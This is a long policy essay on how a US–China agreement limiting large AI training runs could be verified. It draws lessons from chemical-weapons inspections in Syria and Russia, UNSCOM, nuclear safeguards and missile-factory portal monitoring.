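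The case matters for AI because it shows that inspectors may leak deliberately as well as carelessly. Inspectors who believe that their organisation has suppressed a finding have a motive to leak that staff training cannot remove, and the evidence about a training run would often be more ambiguous than a gas cylinder. An AI secretariat should therefore give dissenting inspectors a formal way to record their view for both governments. That would not stop someone who wanted to convince the public, but it would weaken the excuse for leaking.

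### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

An inspecting government can also use the inspection to spy. From 1991 the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons programmes and long-range missiles, using experts and equipment lent largely by governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

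Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, often as an excuse to obstruct them. The reports showed that the accusation was at least partly true. UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. The Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees.

This history counts against the cheapest arrangement for the reference agreement, in which each side lends its own experts. It also shows that who builds the equipment matters as much as where the experts' loyalties lie. A monitoring device that American engineers had built for a Chinese data centre could do its declared job and also transmit other data. The two sides could build such devices together and let the host pick some at random to take apart.

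### The collapse of the biological weapons protocol

In 1995 a group of member states began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. They copied much of the Chemical Weapons Convention's approach to secrecy. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces a draft that was in some ways stricter. Staff would have had to keep secrets indefinitely instead of for five years, and the organisation would have logged every access to a confidential file and kept the log for ten years. A state could also have opened a dispute over a leak that had damaged one of its companies.

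The negotiators had nearly finished the text on confidentiality. Only four passages in the main article and six in its annex were still in square brackets, which mark disagreement. But in July 2001 the United States rejected the whole protocol, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making cheating much easier to detect, and the negotiations collapsed. Daley also blames disputes over biodefence and export controls, so commercial secrecy was only one cause.

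Better rules for handling information could not satisfy an industry that objected to the visits themselves. Chemical manufacturers helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and took part in trial inspections before it came into force, but much of the American pharmaceutical industry opposed routine visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Drug companies also had more to lose from a single sample. Someone who steals a drop of an industrial chemical still needs a factory to make more, but a stolen microbe can multiply in a flask. Stealing a trained AI model's weights is similar to stealing the microbe, because the thief gets the whole product.

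### What a visit to a data centre would expose

The table shows what inspectors might learn at a data centre that the reference agreement covers, and how far managed access could prevent it.

| Secret | How a visit could expose it | Possible protection | What inspectors would still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies them over the network or onto a drive | Inspectors bring no devices and never connect to the servers that store weights | Very little |
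| Training methods | Code, logs, screens and conversations with engineers | The operator hides code and settings, and technicians do the counting | Number of chips, how they are connected, length of the run |
| Customers | Job lists, contracts and labels on equipment | Code numbers replace names | How many large customers there are, and how much computing each uses |
| Military jobs | Job lists, guarded rooms and staff with clearances | Covers over the machines, with the chips still open to counting | That secret work exists, and its greatest possible size |
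| The site's weak points | A walk past the power supply, cooling and security systems | A fixed route and covered security equipment | The general layout, and perhaps how often equipment fails |

The weights are the most valuable item and the easiest to protect when inspectors follow the procedure honestly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the secretariat received a record of 1,000 bytes a day, it would need about 2.7 million years to receive that much data. The danger is that an inspector secretly connects a device or learns how to break in later, and the ban on devices protects better against the first risk than the second.

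Methods are much harder to protect because an inspector could memorise them. An engineer might describe a valuable improvement to a training process in three sentences. Anyone skilled enough to judge whether a training log is genuine could probably also recognise a good idea in it. Technicians should therefore do most of the visits, and the few experts should see logs only when the technicians find a discrepancy.

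Managed access can safely hide military work only if the hidden part is too small for a forbidden run. If each site may cover 3,200 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, one site's covered chips would need about ten years to complete a run of 10^27 operations. But if 70 American sites each covered that many, and engineers managed to link all 224,000 chips, they could finish the run in about 52 days. The agreement would therefore need to limit the total number of covered chips in each country. A limit of 32,000 would lengthen a hidden run to about a year.

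Another CWC protection, anonymity, would be almost useless for data centres. The OPCW can sometimes hide a chemical plant's identity by leaving its name off a document, because thousands of plants resemble one another. There are perhaps 100 large data centres in the two countries, so the number of chips alone would often identify the site.

### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley argues that inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not see are not enough. He wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The idea builds on work by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, who stresses that the inspected side needs proof of control over the information that inspectors collect. The software at the ink factory that reports only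 relevant chemicals is a modest example of such a filter. Most of the Confidentiality Annex instead depends on people obeying the rules after they have seen the secret.

Records that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined, so filtering each one is not sufficient. A series of reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst could compare these records with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when a new model will appear. The other side can also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI, so a laboratory has to judge the risk of each disclosure without knowing what those systems will be able to infer.

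Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis makes cheating easier to detect but also makes leaked information more valuable, so a stronger monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach.

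He proposes that a technical body test how much each monitoring method leaks, including under repeated questions and in combination with other data, and that the agreement limit how long anyone may keep the records. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. No filter can stop intelligence agencies from using their own sources. Lawfare explains that cryptographic methods can prove a result about private data without revealing the data. These methods might make some of the filters much stronger.

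Simpler measures would help in the meantime. The reference agreement already requires a state to reveal that a large run is taking place, where, and on roughly how many chips, so the filter has to protect everything else. If every site sent a record of the same length at the same time each week, whether or not anything had happened, the timing would reveal nothing further about a laboratory's experiments. This would delay reports by up to seven days, which is tolerable for a run of 116 days but uncomfortable for one of 39.

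Each record could also go to the host before it left the site, as samples may under the American rules. The host could read it, keep a copy and confirm that it contained only the agreed information. A digital signature from the monitoring device would reveal any change the host made. The host could still withhold a record, but the secretariat would expect one every week and notice if it was missing.

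## Inspections on demand, and the cases of Syria and Russia

Filters and managed access protect secrets at places that inspectors already visit. Under the CWC, a state that suspects a breach can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. No state is known to have requested one, although investigators have blamed one member, Syria, for a series of chemical attacks, and several governments accuse another, Russia, of poisoning people with nerve agents.

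### From the request to the gate

Suppose one state suspects another of making nerve agent in an undeclared warehouse. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it sends an inspection request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request names the country, the airport where the team should land, the type and size of the site, the rule the other state may be breaking, and the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team travels.

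The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention, and only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote against the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. Because the threshold is based on all members, abstaining in effect helps the inspection go ahead.

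The accused state has no right to refuse, but it can slow the inspectors down. The table shows the timetable for an undeclared site, taken from *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of the landing |
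| Host accepts the accuser's perimeter or proposes another | Within 24 hours of the landing |
| Team reaches the perimeter | Within 36 hours of the landing |
| Talks about the perimeter end | Within 72 hours of the team's arrival there |
| Team enters the site | Within 108 hours of the landing |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| Inspected state receives the draft report | Within 20 days of the end |

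The perimeter is the line around the area to be inspected. The accuser draws it at least ten metres outside any building, and it may not cut through an existing security fence. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), a law student's analysis, predicts that Syria would have proposed a much narrower line. Part X does not allow that, because the host's alternative must include everything inside the accuser's line. A host can still gain by enlarging the area, since inspectors with 84 hours will search a large site less thoroughly. If the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours, the host's line becomes final, so the host has little reason to compromise.

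During the talks, the inspectors can photograph traffic, search lorries that leave the site, and take air and soil samples in a 50-metre strip outside the perimeter. They may not search people who leave, or their private cars. With 12 hours' notice and 108 hours of delay, a host can keep inspectors out for five days after it learns where they are going. Access is faster at a declared Schedule 1, 2 or 3 plant, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing before entry may take no more than three hours.

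A state can also start by asking questions. Article IX obliges the other state to answer within ten days, directly or through the Council, and an accuser that finds the answer inadequate can ask for a group of experts or a special session. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust these steps before it requests an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the text supports its reading. Article IX says that states "should, whenever possible" consult first, without prejudice to the right to an inspection. The negotiators replaced an earlier "shall" with "should".

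### What an American company or president can refuse

American law adds two obstacles for inspectors. A private company has four hours to consent after it receives the notice, according to BIS. If it does not, the government has to seek a criminal search warrant. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the owner refuse "for any reason or no reason", and a judge may issue the warrant only on probable cause, the standard for searching a suspect's home.

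Part X allows for this, because it requires states to take account of their constitutional rules on searches, and the 108 hours leave time to go to a judge. But Article IX requires the accuser only to explain its concern. Evidence that satisfies the OPCW might not convince an American judge, especially if the accuser has withheld its best intelligence.

The other obstacle comes from American law and has no basis in the treaty. The president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. Managed access already protects military secrets, but a presidential refusal would keep the inspectors out altogether. No president is known to have used this power, but other governments that wanted to turn inspectors away could cite the law as a precedent.

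### Why nobody has asked

Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the convention's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, confirmed in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that no state had yet invoked the procedure. The OPCW received no request in 2024 either, though it still trains inspectors for the procedure.

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent but did not ask for an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, thought Washington might not have wanted to reveal the intelligence behind the charge.

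An accuser may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. If it is 80 per cent sure that the other state is cheating, and inspectors would find evidence of real cheating half the time, it should still put the chance of cheating at about 67 per cent after a clean visit (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2)). Many other governments would take a clean report to mean that the accused state was innocent. The accuser can ask again, since the convention sets no limit on requests, but each new request would look more like harassment.

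The accused state could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of its accuser. Greengarden proposes that several states make the request together, so that no single one becomes the target, and expects the Council to block a baseless counter-request. But blocking it would take 31 votes, and eleven members friendly to the accused state could prevent that by abstaining.

Russia has no veto at the OPCW, so protection by a great power is a weaker explanation at this stage than it first appears. Greengarden counts twelve members of the OPCW's Executive Council that condemned Syria and supported the 2018 air strikes, one more than needed to stop the Council from blocking an inspection request.

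The best evidence on these explanations comes from a stronger right that states also left unused. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, the Council told the OPCW to inspect any site that a member state linked to the Syrian weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations had settled the matter. The Council had no power to stop such a visit. Trapp reports that no state invoked this right, so the Council vote cannot have been the main obstacle. He thinks states feared the political risk and worried that a failed inspection would damage the procedure.

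Under the special right, an accuser had just as much reason to fear a clean result, worry about exposing intelligence, and doubt that a finding would have consequences. Russia could veto any action by the UN Security Council, so an accuser would have taken these risks for a finding that might change nothing. This is probably how Russia's status as a great power protected it. Tucker also warned that the longer states went without requesting an inspection, the graver an accusation the first request would seem.

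### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention under threat of attack. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Western governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad and prepared strikes, and Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations eliminated the declared stockpile within about a year.

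The declaration itself was false. From 2014 a small OPCW team compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and Syria repeatedly amended it in response to the team's questions. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and closed only seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared or that inspectors could not account for. The team worked by agreement with the Syrian government and could not search a building against the government's wishes.

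The research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, shows how little a right of access may achieve when the host is reluctant. In November 2016 the Council ordered inspections there twice a year. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW gave notice of a visit on 29 January. Syria postponed it, citing security, and admitted the team on 25 February, more than five weeks after the first notice. Even then the inspectors did not see every area. Later visits found no listed chemicals and nothing inconsistent with the convention, but in April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired 76 missiles at the site, believing it served the weapons programme. Either their intelligence was wrong or the inspections had missed something, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which.

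### Naming the attackers

Reports of attacks with chlorine and other chemicals began again in 2014. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian armed forces for several attacks, including the one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the extension of the investigation's mandate. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted neither a draft decision sponsored by Russia and Iran that questioned the findings nor one sponsored by the United States and three other countries that accepted them.

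In June 2018 member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia could not veto the decision. Syria did not admit the OPCW's new investigation team until after Assad fell, so for more than six years the team had to rely on material from outside the country and on the fact-finding mission's evidence. Its fifth report, published in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack it covered, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people.

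The OPCW's own penalty was modest. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria a list of measures to complete, including a full declaration. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights, among them its vote, but this did not persuade Assad to open the programme.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fled on 8 December 2024. The Director-General visited Damascus two months later, and the new government promised to cooperate. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that evidence gathered since then confirms its earlier assessment that the old government deliberately left important parts of the programme out of its declaration.

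According to the OPCW, inspectors had visited 20 locations by March 2026, and the Syrian authorities had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. One sample from an undeclared site contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another showed signs of nerve agents. Syria may need to declare at least two of the places visited, and more than 100 locations may have been part of the programme. These results prove deception, but they do not yet show how large the hidden part of the programme was.

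In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place and agreed to wait until the area was safe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Somebody had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found pieces that may have come from them. The Syrian government seemed willing to help, but it still lost evidence during the five-month delay.

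Many sites also contain mines and unexploded bombs, and in March the United Nations told the Security Council that further visits were on hold because of fighting in the region. In Rev's transcript of that meeting, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW inspector who led the fact-finding mission from 2015 to 2017, advised scepticism about anything that Assad's weapons experts now offered, since they had misled inspectors for over ten years.

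### Russia and the Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury with a Novichok, a nerve agent from a family that Soviet chemists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm the agent's identity, which it did. Trapp notes that Britain also demanded an explanation from Moscow, but not in the way Article IX prescribes. British officials suggested that Russia had an undeclared Novichok programme, but never formally raised this as a breach.

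Britain would have struggled to choose a site for a challenge inspection. The accuser has to name one, and a few grams of nerve agent can be made on a single laboratory bench in a very large country. If Britain had named the wrong building, Russia would have gained a report saying that inspectors had found no violation.

In August 2020 the opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden identified a Novichok, and the OPCW confirmed the finding. This time Russia's accusers used the formal procedure. In October 2021, 45 states put questions to Russia under Article IX, including what it had done to investigate a poisoning on its own territory. Russia answered within the ten days allowed, mostly by denying the charge and asking questions in return. The 45 states said this did not resolve their concerns, but none requested an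 inspection.

The 2018 vote did not help Navalny's supporters either, because the team it created was to identify attackers only in Syria. Elsewhere the OPCW may give expert help to a state that investigates an attack on its own territory, if that state asks, and in Navalny's case that state was the suspect. In February 2026, two years after Navalny died in a Russian prison, five European governments announced that he had been killed with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that chemists can also make in a laboratory. The Director-General replied that such a use would fall under the convention, and passed the governments' letters to the member states. He has also said, about allegations in Sudan, that his staff have no authority to act on their own initiative.

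### Detection, attribution and response

In both cases the system detected the use of chemical weapons far better than their possession. An attack leaves victims and residues, and in Salisbury laboratories identified the agent within weeks. In Syria inspectors could tell that the declaration was wrong, but not where the missing weapons were. An AI agreement would face the harder problem, because an undeclared training run injures nobody while it is under way.

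Attribution worked technically, but it was slow and its legitimacy remained in dispute. States set up the Syrian missions as the need arose, without an agreed standard of proof, and Trapp observes that this left the missions' conclusions open to challenge by any government with an interest in the case. In March 2026 Russia was still calling the attribution team illegitimate and disputing how investigators had handled the chlorine cylinder from Kafr Zeita. Governments would have raised some of these objections under any rules, but they could have agreed on a standard of proof before any of them had an interest in the outcome.

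The response to violations was the clearest failure. Investigators found the Syrian armed forces responsible for chemical attacks while Assad still ruled, and the consequences were two rounds of air strikes, sanctions by individual governments and the loss of Syria's vote in the treaty body. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain's allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats, also acting outside the treaty.

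The OPCW has dealt successfully with a breach by great powers, though. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their declared chemical weapons. The member states took more than a year to negotiate a decision that avoided the word "non-compliance" and required new timetables, regular reports and visits by the Council. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Patient supervision can therefore work when governments admit a breach and want to fix it, as both did here, but the case is much weaker evidence about secret breaches.

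### Two great powers without a referee

The reference agreement would have only two parties, the United States and China, so no majority could overrule either of them as 82 states overrode Russia in 2018. If inspections needed the approval of a joint council, either side could block every one. The agreement would therefore have to copy the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless an overwhelming majority votes to stop it, which would prevent either party from stopping an inspection alone.

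The timetable would also need to change. An operator could hardly empty a large data centre unseen in the five days that the chemical rules allow. A centre with 32,000 chips, at eight to a server, has 4,000 servers, so workers would have to remove 800 a day while inspectors photographed the lorries. But the operator could stop an undeclared run and erase its records in minutes, and an employee could carry the finished model out on a drive in a private car, which chemical inspectors may not search. The host should therefore have to freeze and seal its logs when the notice arrives, as the host of a chemical inspection must begin recording traffic before the team reaches the site.

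Washington would have to give up the presidential power of refusal, or at least accept that using it counts as a breach. Otherwise Beijing would write the same exception into its own law. American companies could consent to inspections in advance as a condition of operating a large cluster, which would remove the need for a warrant at declared sites. Inspecting an undeclared site would still require one.

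If inspectors prove a breach, neither side can expect help from the Security Council, where both have a veto. Under a duty to warn, the injured state can respond alone by ceasing to declare its own runs. This makes the threat credible, but carrying it out would end the agreement. A government that values the agreement will be tempted to overlook a doubtful case, so smaller penalties, such as extra inspections, would have to come first.

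### Inspections without an accuser

The reference agreement already contains one remedy for governments' reluctance to accuse each other. When records do not match, the technical secretariat itself requests a visit. An agreed measurement, such as a gap between the chips' signed records and the site's electricity use, would trigger the inspection, so neither government would have to accuse the other or reveal a source.

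Whether automatic inspections are practical depends on the rate of false alarms. If 100 large data centres each send one record a week, the secretariat receives 5,200 a year. If one per cent of them raise false alarms, the 52 extra visits, at 18 inspector-days each, would take 936 inspector-days. That would add about a quarter to the 3,600 needed to visit every site twice a year. At ten per cent, the extra visits would take 9,360 inspector-days, more than twice the OPCW's whole effort in 2024. Automatic inspections would be impossible for chemicals, where the mismatch rate in trade figures is 70 per cent.

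Frequent false alarms have a use, because they make a visit almost no evidence of the host's guilt. Suppose there is one real breach a year and the system has a 90 per cent chance of catching it. At the one per cent false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 59 would be genuine. But inspectors who find an innocent explanation 58 times may not look hard the next time.

A cheat would try to stay below the trigger. If an alarm required a discrepancy of five per cent, a site with 32,000 chips could misuse 1,600 of them unnoticed. As with covered chips, small amounts matter in total, since the misused chips at 70 such sites, if linked, could finish a forbidden run in about 103 days. The secretariat would therefore have to add up small discrepancies across each country as well as checking each site. It could also mix random visits with triggered ones, so that a host could not work out the exact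 trigger from the visits.

An automatic trigger does not guarantee inspectors prompt access. The Council had ordered the inspections at Barzah in advance, but Syria still delayed the first by 27 days, more than two-thirds of a 39-day training run. The agreement would need a fixed deadline for entry, after which refusal alone would bring a penalty that both sides had already accepted.

They also do not work at a hidden site, because it sends no records. A national chip inventory might show that 32,000 chips are missing, but not where they are. That gap could automatically oblige the state to explain within ten days, as under Article IX. If the state failed to do so, the other side could demand an inspection, but it would still have to choose the place and risk being wrong.

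A fixed quota of inspections would reduce that risk, because each side could use its share every year without giving a reason. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, gave each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and the two countries carried out 328 before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Inspectors visited only declared bases, so the visits are weak evidence that either government would admit inspectors elsewhere. They do show that rivals will inspect each other regularly when an inspection does not imply an accusation. Russia refused to resume the visits in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and the quota gave the United States no way to compel it.

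## Sites that serve both civilian and military users

New START inspectors went to military bases and OPCW inspectors mostly go to commercial factories, but a large data centre can serve both military and commercial users. Suppose a Chinese cloud company has 50,000 advanced chips in one building and rents 5,000 of them to the army. Inspectors with access to the whole building would learn defence secrets. If the two governments exempted the army's part, the company could move more chips into it, and nobody outside would know when that part had enough chips for an undeclared training run.

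Daley points out that someone checking a cluster's chips, network traffic and workload could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities support national security work.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties to explain why states have managed to control some dual-use technologies and not others. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, whether its military and civilian versions need different production methods, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert it. Battleships have heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspectors. Uranium enrichment is at the other extreme, because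 the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, and it determines how much an inspection reveals. Nuclear technology has few uses, mostly in isolated places, so an inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. But an inspector at a civilian drone factory would learn how well the country could produce many kinds of military drone.

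Vaynman and Volpe place a technology in a "dead zone" when its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and it is highly integrated, because checking compliance then requires access so close that it reveals too much. Of the 24 weapons technologies they examined, five have been in the dead zone at some point: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since 1970. Governments failed to agree on limits for almost all of them, and the one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, though states could then respond only after the damage was done.

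The pattern fits the history, but five cases are few, and governments may simply not have wanted to limit motor vehicles. The study also leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it offers no direct evidence about AI chips.

The theory's forecast concerns military uses of AI, whereas the reference agreement covers every training run above 10^27 operations, whoever ordered it. The secretariat does not need to know whether a run is military, so poor distinguishability does less harm than the theory predicts, though high integration does just as much harm as predicted. If the two governments exempt military work, they have to agree on what counts as military, which makes poor distinguishability a problem again.

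### Full coverage: the chemical model

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers armed forces but permits military uses that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a weapon, such as burning poisonous hydrazine as rocket fuel. It also lets states make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for all permitted purposes. It may make them for protective purposes at one small declared facility and at one other site limited to ten kilograms a year. OPCW inspectors visit these facilities, including those owned by defence ministries, such as Porton Down in Britain.

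Governments have accepted chemical weapons inspections at military sites for almost thirty years. The serious accusations, against Syria and Russia, concerned undeclared weapons, so they do not count against inspecting military sites. But as Vaynman and Volpe observe, only a few specialised units ever handled chemical weapons, so an inspector in a protective laboratory learns little about the rest of the army. An inspector at an army data centre might learn much more, given how widely the Chinese army wants to use AI.

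For AI, full coverage would mean each state declares its military clusters and training runs on the same terms as commercial ones. Inspectors would count chips hidden under covers, and the state would report the size and dates of a run but not its purpose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives some reason to think governments could tolerate this. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and many states have let inspectors work close to secrets.

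Disclosing the date of a large military training run lets an enemy know when to expect a new capability, which disclosing the address of a missile base does not. A defence ministry could object on these grounds, but giving such notice is the purpose of a duty to warn. A government that will not disclose its military runs is objecting to the agreement itself, and better inspection methods will not change its mind.

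In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for the difficult case where a treaty has to cover armies' secret AI work. They still think a few years of serious effort could make rules on computation in data centres verifiable. One scheme combines purpose-built monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked and trust to process confidential evidence. They are much more pessimistic about AI in weapons, and expect only limited verification there even after five years of work.

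### Open-ended exemptions: nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections, known as safeguards. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no such duty, but each has voluntarily offered to accept some inspections.

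The American offer covers all nuclear facilities except those associated with activities of "direct national security significance". The government draws up the list of covered facilities and may add or remove sites as it sees fit. According to *IAEA Safeguards*, a page by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission last updated in December 2020, the list held close to 300 facilities. The IAEA had selected about 20 for inspection since 1980 and was then inspecting only one, a vault at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina.

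China's offer is narrower. Its agreement, published by the IAEA as *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), applies only to peaceful facilities that China designates. China can take a facility off the list. It can also withdraw nuclear material from a listed facility by notifying the IAEA, and safeguards on that material then end.

Both countries are allowed to make nuclear weapons, so these arrangements were not meant to catch cheating. According to the NRC, the American offer was supposed to show other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Copying it to catch cheating on an AI agreement would be a mistake, because under the same wording either government could declare that a commercial data centre had national security significance and train whatever it liked there.

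The standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons contains a better model. Such a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, mainly to fuel submarines, but must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the IAEA about using this clause. An AI agreement could go further and fix in advance the quantity a state may withdraw.

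### How large an exempt cluster could be

If each state may keep some chips that inspectors never see, a quota of about 32,000 would leave no margin. As with the declaration rules, that many chips, at 10^15 operations per second each, would complete a forbidden run in a year. The table shows how long the chips in different quotas would take to reach the threshold on their own, if they were twice as fast, and together with the 50,000 chips that a one per cent error could hide in an inventory of five million.

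| Exempt chips | Time to 10^27 operations | With chips twice as fast | With 50,000 missing chips added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 9.9 years | 5 years | 218 days |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 193 days |
| 32,000 | 362 days | 181 days | 141 days |
| 100,000 | 116 days | 58 days | 77 days |

Chips improve quickly, so the agreement should set the quota in operations per second, not number of chips. Under a quota of 10^19 operations per second, equal to 10,000 chips at the speed assumed for today's chips, a forbidden run would take more than three years even if the army replaced all its hardware.

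The quota, like the limit on covered chips, has to apply to the whole country. This is especially important if developers learn to train one model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, as Harack and colleagues assume.

The last column shows that a small exemption matters less than an accurate inventory. The missing chips alone would need 231 days, and a quota of 10,000 shortens that by only 38 days.

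An army might find 10,000 chips too few to run its models, let alone train them. To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, a model needs about two operations for each parameter it uses. A model that uses a trillion parameters would therefore produce at most five million tokens per second on the whole quota, enough for 100,000 people or programs at 50 tokens per second each. Actual output would be much lower, because chips running a model often wait for data from memory. That might be enough for staff work at headquarters, but probably not for software that analyses the output of thousands of sensors all day. The army could run the rest of its systems on declared chips under managed access.

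### Counting at the gate: Votkinsk

A quota is useful only if the other side can check compliance without entering the exempt building. American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory had a similar task under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they could watch the exits around the clock and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant.

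The Votkinsk factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. Inspectors could distinguish them because the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. The inspectors weighed and measured each wagon large enough to hold a banned missile, and could X-ray the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened. The Soviet Union allowed these inspections of a missile it was still deploying, while keeping the rest of the factory secret.

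The X-ray machine caused the worst dispute. In late February 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of its data. When a wagon carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March, they refused to let the Americans scan it, and it stood in the American compound until 9 March. That day the Soviets opened the canister for a visual check, then sent out this wagon and two more without scans. The US secretary of state protested, a joint team of experts spent five days at the plant, and the machine was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Until then, the inspectors still had the older checks by hand and eye.

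INF monitoring at Votkinsk ended in May 2001, but Americans continued to watch the gate under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) until it expired in 2009. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a Pentagon fact sheet from 2007, explains that START did not allow X-ray images but required the Russians to mark each missile with a unique identifier, which the monitors recorded. The two treaties show that rivals can keep up this kind of check for decades, but not that it would catch a cheat who builds the banned item elsewhere. The missile that Washington said in 2014 broke the INF Treaty came from another design bureau and first flew years after the INF monitors left.

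At an exempt data centre, monitors would record the serial number of every chip that entered or left. They would not need to watch for a trained model leaving over a network cable, because a cluster within its quota could not finish a forbidden run in time. They would have to look harder for smuggling than the monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant did, because a chip is small enough to fit in a rucksack. But at ten chips a day in rucksacks, the host would need six years to raise a cluster from 10,000 chips to 32,000. The serious risk is chips hidden in a lorryload of other equipment, so the monitors would need an X-ray machine that both sides had tested before the agreement took effect.

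The electricity supply allows a second check from outside the fence. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts and 32,000 need 48 megawatts. The two sides could agree on a power line that cannot carry more than 15 megawatts. A meter might reveal when the army was busy, but a limit on the line would not. The monitors would also have to ensure that the host had no large generators inside.

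### Separate buildings

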